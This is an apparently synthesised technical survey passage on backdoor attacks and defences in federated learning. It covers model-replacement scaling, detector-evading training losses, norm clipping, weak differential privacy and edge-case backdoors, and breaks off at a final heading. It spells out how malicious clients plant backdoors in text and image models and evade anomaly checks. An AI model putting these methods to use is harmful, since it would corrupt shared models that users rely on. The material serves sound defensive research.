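# Defending federated and distributed learning against backdoors planted by malicious clients

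## How federated training works and where a backdoor can enter

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting that data. Each party, or client (a phone, a hospital, a bank), trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the text people type and the photographs they take could train useful models, but much of it is private. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 Google was using the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting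 credit risk.

In federated training, the server never receives the clients' training data. This protects the clients' privacy, but it also lets each client train its copy of the model on any data it chooses. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses, while the model otherwise works normally.

### One round of federated averaging

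A neural network contains a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer mistakes on a set of examples. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round of federated training into five steps. The server selects some clients (a phone may qualify only when it is idle, charging and on wi-fi) and sends them the current global model. Each selected client trains the model on its local data. The server then aggregates the results the clients send back and uses the aggregate to update the global model. A typical phone application needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

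The standard rule for the aggregation step is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed and which remains the most widely used, as Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. In symbols:

$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w)$$

Here $w$ is the global model at the start of the round, $S$ is the set of selected clients, $w_i$ is client $i$'s model after local training, $n_i$ is its number of training examples, and $n_S$ is the total number of examples across the selected clients. The difference $w_i - w$ is the client's update.

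Suppose a model has a single weight, 0.50, and three clients train copies of it on 100, 300 and 600 examples. If their copies end at 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55, the updates are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.05. Weighted by each client's share of the data, the updates sum to 0.01 − 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.01, so the new global weight is 0.51. If the first client falsely reports 9,100 examples instead of 100, the new global weight is 0.591, close to that client's own 0.60. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out this weakness. Many security experiments avoid it by counting every client's update equally, with a factor of $1/K$ for $K$ selected clients. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a common test suite for attacks and defences, does so for this reason.

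Averaging the weights of separately trained networks may not produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. The average of a pair was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it fitted the full training set better than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, since every selected client begins the round from the same $w$.

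Averaging also dilutes each client's update. With 1,000 equally weighted clients, only a thousandth of each update is added to the global model, though an attacker can offset this by scaling up its update before sending it.

### Phones and organisations

The effect of one malicious client depends on the kind of federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device training, on phones and similar devices, from cross-silo training, among a few organisations.

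| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other small devices | Hospitals, banks, companies, data centres |
| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Most or all |
| One client takes part | Probably once at most | In most or every round |
| Server can address a particular client | No | Yes |

Suppose ten million phones are eligible, the server samples 1,000 per round, and training lasts 5,000 rounds. Each phone is then selected 0.5 times on average over the whole run. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the phones, or 1,000 of them, gets one selected in roughly one round in ten. In a federation of ten hospitals, by contrast, a single malicious hospital supplies a tenth of the updates in every round and can adapt as training goes on. A defender can build up a record of a client's behaviour only if the server can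 recognise that client when it returns.

*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, notes that researchers have paid less attention to cross-silo training.

### Clients whose data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn separately from the same source. Clients would hold IID data if someone shuffled all the examples and divided them among the clients. Real clients hold whatever data their owners produce, so their data are non-IID.

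McMahan and colleagues built an extreme example of uneven client data from a standard set of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients held images of only two digits. Local training on only threes and eights does nothing to preserve the model's accuracy on sevens. With one typical choice of settings, FedAvg took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data.

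Clients' data ordinarily differ in irregular ways. Avent and colleagues give the examples of kangaroos, which are photographed only in Australia or in zoos, handwriting, which slants differently from person to person, and next-word choices, which vary by region. Some clients also have far more data than others. Honest updates therefore disagree with one another, sometimes strongly, so an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

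### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoor attack on a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The firm adds training images that carry a small mark, called the trigger, and a wrong label. The network learns to associate the mark with that label while also learning the real task. In one demonstration, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign made a traffic-sign classifier report a speed limit, while accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point. A customer who tested the network on ordinary photographs would have accepted it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to federated training, where the attacker is one of the participants.

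Two numbers describe the outcome, and nearly every experiment on the subject reports both. Let $f$ be the trained model, $\tilde D$ a set of test inputs that carry the trigger, $\tau$ the label the attacker wants, and $D$ a set of ordinary test inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$. Then, in the form Nguyen and colleagues give,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x \in \tilde D : f(x) = \tau\}}{|\tilde D|}, \qquad \text{main-task accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}}{|D|}$$

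The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 stop signs with a Post-it as speed limit signs, the ASR is 90%. Both attacker and defender want high main-task accuracy, but the attacker wants a high ASR and the defender wants a low one. Either goal is easy to meet alone. For example, a server that discarded every update would keep backdoors out but would never train the model.

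Triggers differ in whether the attacker has to alter the input once the model is in use. A pixel-pattern trigger is a fixed mark that the attacker must add to each digital image before the model receives it, such as the small "x" that Gu and colleagues placed in the corner of a handwritten digit. A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself. In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Nobody has to alter the image, so the error can affect users who have no connection to the attacker. Semantic triggers also work in text, where a backdoored keyboard completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose.

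The line between marks and scenes is not sharp. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses as the trigger in a hair colour classifier. Their malicious clients used an image-editing model to add the glasses to training photographs, but the attacker could wear a real pair to trigger the deployed model. The attack reached high success rates under FedAvg and under four defences. Most federated experiments still use artificial patches, which Herath and colleagues argue are easier for defences to isolate than natural features. Good results against patches are therefore weak evidence about how well a defence handles natural triggers.

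Edge-case triggers are genuine but rare inputs. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to label aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines livery as trucks. Formally, they use a set of labelled examples whose inputs each have probability at most $p$ under the normal data distribution, for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude zero because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect. Rarity helps the attacker because honest clients hold few such images, so their training does little to correct the wrong label, and because the server's tests are unlikely to contain one.

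### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

The usual threat model (the assumptions about what each side can do) follows Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker fully controls one or more clients, including their data, their training procedure, and the weights they submit, which the attacker may edit by hand. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round, but does not control the aggregation rule or the honest clients' training. Herath and colleagues add that the attacker cannot tamper with the server's test data and, once the model is deployed, can only give it inputs.

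A weaker attacker, who can corrupt the data on a client but cannot change the training software, is limited to data poisoning. A stronger attacker can manipulate training or the update directly, which is called model poisoning. Model poisoning is more dangerous because the attacker can submit weights that no data set would produce, but it is also harder because the attacker must break into the device. Unlike an attacker who corrupts only the data, one who has broken in can also read the global model whenever the server sends it to that device.

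Researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. Dao and colleagues assume 10% in their tests, and Herath and colleagues assume 10% to 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, consider such figures unrealistic for phones. A quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations, for example, would be 250 million devices. They estimate a realistic maximum of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Wang and colleagues needed 0.5% to 1% of users for their edge-case backdoors, which exceeds those limits by less than the 10% to 20% used in the other tests. For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software keep attackers out. That argument only concerns how likely a compromise is. If one hospital in ten were compromised, the attacker would still have the 10%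 of clients that the experiments assume.

Most work assumes that the server is honest, since whoever controls it can alter the model directly. Assumptions about what the server can inspect vary. Dao and colleagues let it read every individual update but give it no clean data, on the ground that holding such data conflicts with the privacy that federated learning promises. Some defences assume that the server has a small clean data set. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server learns only the sum of the updates. A defence that works under one of these assumptions may be impossible under another.

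### Attacks that only wreck accuracy

Much of the mathematics that defenders borrow addresses untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to fail on ordinary inputs or training to break down. Researchers who study this problem call clients Byzantine if they may send anything at all, whether from malice or a fault. A client that plants a backdoor is Byzantine in this sense, but it has a narrower goal. Robust aggregation rules typically come with a proof that training still converges to a good model. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe, convergence does not guarantee integrity, because a backdoored model has also converged and is still accurate on its main task.

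Shejwalkar and colleagues found that untargeted data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on a handwriting task only from 83.4% to 81.4% under plain averaging, and that simple defences removed most of the damage from stronger attacks. They concluded that deployed federated learning is highly robust. That conclusion does not apply to backdoors, because the experiments measured lost accuracy, which a competent backdoor attacker tries to avoid causing.

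Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples because a backdoor attacker creates the model's mistake during training. An adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a mistake that an honestly trained model already makes.

### Five points at which a defence can act

Defenders can intervene at five points between a client's data and the model's answer. The first is the client, where honest participants can train in a way that resists or undoes the backdoor, or add noise to what they send. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, describes defences during local training as needing few resources and compatible with secure aggregation. These defences cannot be enforced on a malicious client, because the attacker can replace the code that runs there.

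Before aggregation, the server can examine the updates, for instance by grouping similar ones, and discard those that look suspicious. This requires access to individual updates. During aggregation, it can replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to outliers, such as the median of each weight. Nguyen and colleagues and Dao and colleagues both distinguish filtering from aggregation this way, although many methods combine the two.

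After training, a defender can try to repair the model, for example by removing the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean data. This requires clean data that represent the clients' own, and such data are hard to obtain in a federated system.

The last point at which a defence can act is prediction. Certified defences guarantee that an attack will not change the answer to a given test input as long as the number of malicious clients, or the size of the change to the input, stays under a stated limit. These defences reduce ordinary accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on a standard image task with 1,000 clients, plain averaging reached 86.6%, while the two certified methods reached 74.2% and 64.1%.

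## The model-replacement attack

A malicious client can train on triggered, mislabelled examples and send back the result, but one such update usually fails to plant a lasting backdoor. Averaging dilutes the update, and honest training in later rounds removes most of what is left. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame the averaging with an attack they called model replacement. The attacker multiplies its update before sending it, so that the average comes out as the attacker's own model.

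### Why ordinary poisoning fails

Dilution grows with the number of honest clients. In a handwritten-digit experiment from *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning* (2024), a single attacker that did not scale its update reached an ASR of 39.59% among ten devices and 9.74% among fifty. Adding more poisoned data does not overcome dilution. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave one of ten clients 1,000 copies of a single mislabelled image, and the global model still did not learn the wrong label.

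An attacker who takes part often enough can plant a backdoor without scaling its updates. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested eight triggers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One unscaled update produced an average ASR of 1.68%, while unscaled updates in every round for 200 rounds produced an average of 85.86%. A malicious hospital could attack this way, but a phone that the server selects at most once could not.

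Honest training erases backdoors because it changes the weights that encode them. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with a backdoor that depends on a single weight, which the attacker has raised. If the weight also matters for the main task, honest clients may lower it in any later round, so the chance that the attacker's change survives falls as training goes on. Neural networks tend to lose the ability to do an old task as they learn a new one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

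### Deriving the scaled update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's rule as

$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i \in S} (w_i - w)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the whole federation (not the number of examples), and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which controls how far the global model moves in each round. If the server selects $K$ clients and sets $\eta = n/K$, the rule reduces to a plain average.

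Suppose the attacker, client $m$, has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants the next global model to equal it. Setting $w^{\text{next}} = X$ and solving for the model the attacker must submit gives

$$\tilde w_m = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w) + w - \sum_{i \in S,\, i \neq m} (w_i - w)$$

The attacker cannot see the last sum, which contains the honest clients' updates. Near convergence, however, those updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and roughly cancel. The attacker therefore leaves the sum out and submits

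$$\tilde w_m \approx \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w) + w$$

This is the attacker's ordinary update, $X - w$, multiplied by a scale factor $\gamma = n/\eta$. If the server instead weights clients by how many examples they have, the factor becomes $n_S/n_m$, as Wang and colleagues note. The attacker then has to know or guess $n_S$, the total number of examples in the round.

If a server selects all ten of its equally weighted clients and takes a plain average of their updates, the scale factor is ten. Suppose one weight of the global model is 0.50 and the attacker's backdoored model needs it to be 0.80, so the attacker's unscaled update is +0.30. Near the end of training, the nine honest updates are small and sum to −0.01. Without scaling, the new weight is 0.50 + (0.30 − 0.01)/10 = 0.529, and the backdoor is mostly lost. If the attacker sends +3.00 instead, the new weight is 0.50 + (3.00 − 0.01)/10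 = 0.799, almost exactly the target. Early in training, the honest clients might all push the weight the same way, say by −0.20 each. The new weight would then be 0.50 + (3.00 − 1.80)/10 = 0.62, well short of 0.80 even with scaling.

Honest updates may not cancel well in practice. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that the updates did not cancel in their experiments, and chose a factor between 1 and the number of clients by trial. They needed larger factors when the clients' data were more alike. Wang and colleagues add that the attacker must know quantities such as the number of users almost exactly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that an attacker can raise the factor round by round and check each new global model for the backdoor, but this requires taking part in several rounds, which few phones do. In their word-prediction tests,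 however, the factor did not have to be exact. Factors below $n/\eta$ still gave a high ASR, and factors well above it did not ruin main-task accuracy.

### The original experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. The second was next-word prediction on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The scale factor was about 100 in both tasks.

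When the server selected one attacker in a single round, the ASR immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy was unaffected. Data poisoning without scaling failed to plant the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues found the same difference on CIFAR-10 in 2024, where a scale factor of 100 raised the average ASR from 1.68% to 99.82%. A single scaled update could also plant ten word-prediction backdoors, each with an ASR of at least 90%.

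Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured the average ASR over 100 rounds for attackers who controlled several clients. On CIFAR-10, model replacement by 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning by 20%. On Reddit, model replacement needed 8 compromised clients out of 80,000 to reach an average ASR of 50%, whereas data poisoning needed 400. The figure of 400 is uncertain, because the paper's results section gives 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000. The 8 clients are 0.01% of the total, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the realistic maximum for model poisoning on phones.

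The attacker had an advantage in the image experiments because no honest client held pictures with the backdoor feature. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used digits from 3,383 writers and tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. They removed the earlier advantage by allowing honest clients to hold the same sevens with correct labels. The attack grew weaker once the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of clients.

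### How long a backdoor lasts

Scaling gets the backdoor into the global model, but later training can still remove it. How long the backdoor lasts depends heavily on when it is planted. In a 10,000-round training run on Reddit data, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the model quickly lost backdoors planted in the very early rounds, when clients were all training it on the same common words and their combined updates were large. Backdoors planted after about round 1,000 tended to last, because by then honest updates largely cancelled each other out and changed the relevant weights less.

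The choice of trigger also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Green cars made a less durable backdoor than striped walls, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' own pictures. Rare phrases lasted longer than common ones. In a word-prediction model, 94% of the weights belong to individual words, and a client updates only the weights of words that occur in its data, so honest training seldom touches the weights of a rare trigger. However, honest training on images that resemble the poisoned ones can reinforce the backdoor if those images already carry the attacker's target label. In *Chameleon* (2023), Dai and Li call such images facilitators.

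The decline is not always steady. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the ASR drop after the attack and then rise again with no attacker present. They explain that the attacker trains in small steps and finds a backdoored model close to the global one, surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps, which first move the global model away from the backdoored one, but later training often leads it to another backdoored model. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar rebound on CIFAR-10, to nearly 70% after 100 rounds, while the ASR on three other image sets fell towards zero.

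In tests by Dao and colleagues, a higher server learning rate made the model learn a fixed-pattern backdoor faster, but also lose it faster once the attack stopped.

Published backdoor lifespans vary so widely that a single figure means little without its experimental conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary Reddit backdoor fell below 50% ASR within 11 rounds of the attacker's departure and reached zero after 24. Their server limited the length of updates, which prevents full replacement. Dao and colleagues let 10% of Reddit clients carry out replacement attacks for 200 rounds, and the ASR stayed above 95% for another 200 rounds after they stopped. Many researchers do not measure lifespan. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that divide a trigger among several clients, found that 12 of 19 studies reported no period of purely honest training after the attack. Later attackers have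 designed updates to make the backdoor last longer.

### Making the update look normal

A server that can inspect updates may reject those that look unusual. Constrain-and-scale, also from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, builds the server's detector into the attacker's training. A network learns by reducing a number called the loss, which measures its errors. The attacker minimises

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

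The first term measures classification errors on batches that mix clean and backdoored examples (20 backdoored images out of 64 on CIFAR-10), so it covers both the main task and the backdoor. The second term is the detector's anomaly score. If the server compares the direction of each submitted model with that of the global model, the score can be one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A lower $\alpha$ gives more weight to evasion. Once the model has learned the backdoor well enough, the attacker stops training and scales the result before submitting it. The method assumes the attacker knows how the detector works.

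Train-and-scale is simpler and suits detectors that look only at the size of an update. The attacker trains $X$ without any anomaly term and then scales the update to the greatest length $S$ that the detector allows:

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - w \rVert}$$

Suppose the limit is 10 and the trained update has length 0.5, so the attacker can scale it by 20. If full replacement needs a factor of 100, one scaled update moves the global model a fifth of the way to $X$, and five colluding clients sending the same update move it all the way. With 5 attackers among 100 selected clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached an ASR of 50% on the Reddit task while every malicious update stayed within the normal range. If the server keeps the limit $S$ secret, the attacker can estimate it by training several honest models and measuring their updates, or by sending longer and longer updates from one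 compromised client until the server bans it.

Train-and-scale worked better than constrain-and-scale against defenses that only limit the length of updates, because unrestricted training strengthens the weights that matter most to the backdoor. Constrain-and-scale achieved a higher ASR against the cosine detector while staying closer to the global model. Neither method is needed against Krum, an aggregation rule that selects one client's model instead of averaging, because Krum is likely to choose an unscaled backdoored model that is close to the global one.

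### The boosted attack of Bhagoji and colleagues

Bhagoji and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time. In their main experiments, ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious, trained a classifier for pictures of clothing. The attacker wanted the model to label one image of a sandal as a sneaker. It trained on that image with the wrong label, multiplied the update by ten, and sent it to the server. After three rounds, the global model gave the image the wrong label with high confidence, while its accuracy on other images continued to improve.

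This plain version was easy to detect because the malicious update on its own produced a much less accurate model than the global one, and its distances from the other updates were abnormal. Bhagoji and colleagues added two terms to the attacker's loss, one for errors on ordinary training data and one for distance from the honest clients' average update in the previous round. They boosted only the part of the training that served the backdoor, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled the whole update. With these additions, the update passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. Another version alternated ten steps towards looking normal with one step towards the wrong label, and escaped detection in almost every round.

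The two groups disagree about which attack is more useful. Bhagoji and colleagues write that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. The Reddit results partly support them, since early backdoors worked for only a short time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that boosting amounts to a higher learning rate on the backdoor examples, which makes the model forget the backdoor faster, so the attacker has to take part in every round. They recommend lowering the attacker's learning rate instead. The ten-client experiments cannot settle this, because the attacker did take part in every round and training ended after 40 rounds at most. For an attacker the server rarely selects, the 2018 single-round results are more relevant. A company in a small federation could use either method.

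### The length of a scaled update

Multiplying an update by 100 also makes it 100 times as long. In Sun and colleagues' digit experiments, the server selected 30 clients per round, and in most rounds 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. An attacker whose trained update had a length of 2 would have to multiply it by 30, giving a length of 60, to replace the model.

An attacker can shorten the update by choosing an easier backdoor. With a scale factor of 80, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3 to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" increased it to 89.5. Colluding clients can also divide the update among themselves. A lone attacker who aims for full replacement in one round is less able to keep the update short. The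 server can counter this attack by shrinking any update that exceeds a fixed length. When Dao and colleagues ran single-round replacement attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.4% under plain averaging and 0.0% with such a limit.

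## Norm clipping and small amounts of noise

Norm clipping limits how far any one client can move the global model. The server measures the length, or norm, of each update (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights) and shrinks any update that is longer than a bound $M$:

$$\text{clip}_M(\Delta) = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

An update no longer than $M$ passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction, but its length falls to $M$.

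Suppose again that there are ten equally weighted clients, and that the attacker's trained update has length 1. The attacker multiplies it by ten to replace the model, so the update has length 10 and contributes 1.0 to the average. If the server clips updates to a maximum length of 1, it contributes only 0.1, the same as an honest update of length 1.

A server could also discard updates that exceed the norm bound instead of clipping them. Sun and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent because they assume that the attacker knows the bound and never exceeds it. Clipping still limits such an attacker, so the server doesn't need to keep the bound secret.

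### Early tests of clipping and weak noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on their digit task. The attacker took part in every round, alongside 29 other clients, and targeted about 300 sevens written by 30 people. It kept the norm of its update within $M/30$, where $M$ is the clipping bound, so that the update just met the bound after being multiplied by 30. A bound of 3 stopped this attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 failed to stop it. Most honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 rarely changed them.

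The server can also add a little random noise:

$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S} \text{clip}_M(\Delta_i) + z$$

Here $K$ is the number of selected clients, and $z$ contains a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Differential privacy uses the same two steps but needs much more noise for its formal guarantee, so researchers call this version weak differential privacy, or weak DP. In the digit experiments, adding noise weakened the attack that a bound of 5 had not stopped, and reduced accuracy only slightly. The amount of noise is unclear, because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance and a figure gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.158, about six times as much noise.

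Clipping and noise worked less well in later tests on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that on Reddit comments, clipping with a bound of 10 left three backdoors with ASRs of about 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding weak noise lowered the first two only to 57% and 55%. On a set of tweets, clipping lowered the ASR to about 43%, and adding noise lowered it to about 35%.

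Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that their attack survived clipping and noise when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Clipping bounds low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

### Choosing the bound

A bound that suits one system may not suit another. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) used digits from the same number of writers as Sun and colleagues but a different network. A bound of 1.0 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, and on CIFAR-10 a bound of 5.0 did the same. Both bounds barely reduced accuracy. Bounds of 0.1 on the digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 were too tight, because honest clients had to shrink their updates so much that training slowed unnecessarily.

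Honest updates shrink as the model converges, so a fixed bound that fits the early rounds later lets an attacker send a much longer update than honest clients do. The server can avoid this by setting a new bound each round based on the lengths of the updates it receives.

The average update length is a poor basis for the clipping bound because the attacker can inflate it. If nine honest updates have length 1 and the attacker's has length 10, the average is 1.9 but the median is still 1. A minority of malicious clients cannot push the median beyond the range of honest lengths. But clipping at the median would shorten about half of all updates, so Lycklama and colleagues set the bound at 1.5 times the median. This stopped backdoors on common inputs without slowing training.

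Another way to set the bound is to drop the longest and shortest updates and average the lengths of the rest. *FTA* (2023), a paper on a stealthier backdoor attack, reports that this rule held back earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on a dataset of handwritten characters. In the tenth round, honest updates on the handwritten characters had lengths of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 on pictures of clothing, so the bound was higher and allowed larger malicious updates.

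Even the median may be too loose a bound, because an update clipped to it can still be longer than many honest ones. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) therefore adds a second, smaller bound equal to the length of the shortest update in the round. A single client can make this second bound very small by sending a near-zero update, which it cannot do to the median.

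*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) also gives a theoretical argument against clipping at a fixed bound before robust aggregation. The guarantee it considers requires the server's result to stay close to the average of the honest updates, with an allowed error that depends on how much those updates differ. The paper proves that clipping at any fixed bound breaks this guarantee. For example, if all honest updates are identical and have length 2, the result must equal them exactly, but a bound of 1 cuts them in half.

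Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping, takes as input the number $f$ of malicious clients that the server wants to tolerate among $n$. The server sorts the updates by length and clips the longest $k$ to the length of the next one, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

With ten clients and one attacker, $k$ is 1, so the server shortens the longest update to the length of the second longest. This keeps the original guarantee with an error constant at most three times as large, and the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest update. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 17 very different clients, one malicious, the method raised the worst-case accuracy of a median-based rule from 13.7% to 62.7%. However, the test used untargeted attacks, and the guarantee does not rule out a backdoor in an update of ordinary length.

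### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang and colleagues answered Sun and colleagues in 2020 with backdoors on rare inputs, such as aeroplanes in Southwest livery. To stay inside the bound, their attacker uses projected gradient descent. It trains in the usual small steps but regularly checks how far its model $w_i$ has moved from the global model $w$. If the distance exceeds a limit $\delta$, the attacker moves the model straight back to that distance:

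$$w_i \leftarrow w + \delta\,\frac{w_i - w}{\lVert w_i - w \rVert}$$

Training then continues from there. The attacker looks for a small-norm update that carries the backdoor, instead of training a larger one that the server would clip. If the attacker also plans to scale the update, it chooses a smaller $\delta$ so that the scaled update stays within the server's norm bound.

Sun and colleagues' attacker had already trained in this way, but honest clients could hold the same sevens with correct labels. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker inputs that honest clients mostly lacked, such as pictures of Southwest aeroplanes. With 200 clients on CIFAR-10, ten selected per round and one attacker in every tenth round, the aeroplane backdoor got past both a clipping bound of 2 and weak DP. An attacker who only poisoned data, without projection or scaling, also got past clipping, but more slowly.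 The attack weakened as more honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest aeroplanes, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of the pictures.

More noise suppressed the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy fell further on Southwest aeroplanes, the kind of rare data the attacker had chosen, than on aeroplanes in general. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where weak DP reduced the ASR of a projected edge-case attack from 63.7% to 15.8% but lowered main-task accuracy from 88.2% to 72.1%. On digits, accuracy hardly changed, but the ASR fell only from 88.4% to 85.0%.

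Rare words give the attacker the same advantage in text. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the weights for a few rare words. The backdoor grew a little more slowly under the tightest norm bound that preserved accuracy on clean text, but it ended up nearly as strong as without clipping. The ASR was still about 75% with enough noise to noticeably harm the main task.

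### Theoretical claims about existence and detection

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to rule out in principle. Their main theorem links them to adversarial examples. Suppose that, for every edge-case input, some change smaller than $\varepsilon$ makes the network give the attacker's label. Under certain conditions, the attacker can then get the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights $W_l$ of one layer to new weights $W_l'$, with

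$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

Here $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge-case examples. The layer turns each example into a list of numbers, called its activations, and $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of these activations. It is close to zero when some of the lists are nearly linear combinations of others.

In the proof, the new layer must produce the same output as the old layer on ordinary examples, and on each edge-case example it must produce the old layer's output for the altered input. These requirements form a system of linear equations, which has a solution if no example's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which was an unsolved problem.

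The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It covers only fully connected networks with ReLU activations and weight matrices of norm at most 1. The condition on the activations also requires a layer with at least as many units as there are ordinary and edge-case examples combined, which is unrealistic for a large training set. The theorem shows that backdoored weights exist, but not that a malicious client can reach them when the server averages and clips its updates.

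Detecting a backdoor can be hard even for a defender who has the trained network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input. Checking whether the two agree on all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. This result is about the hardest cases, and a defender may still find a backdoor in a particular network.

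The second result assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the same range. Wang and colleagues construct a network and a correct function that differ only in an exponentially small region. Searches that follow the network's gradient are very unlikely to find this region, because the functions are flat elsewhere. For example, if the two functions differ only where the average of 1,000 coordinates exceeds 3/4, a random input falls there with probability below $e^{-125}$. The construction shows that such backdoors are possible, but not that attackers in federated training produce them.

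### One large push and many small ones

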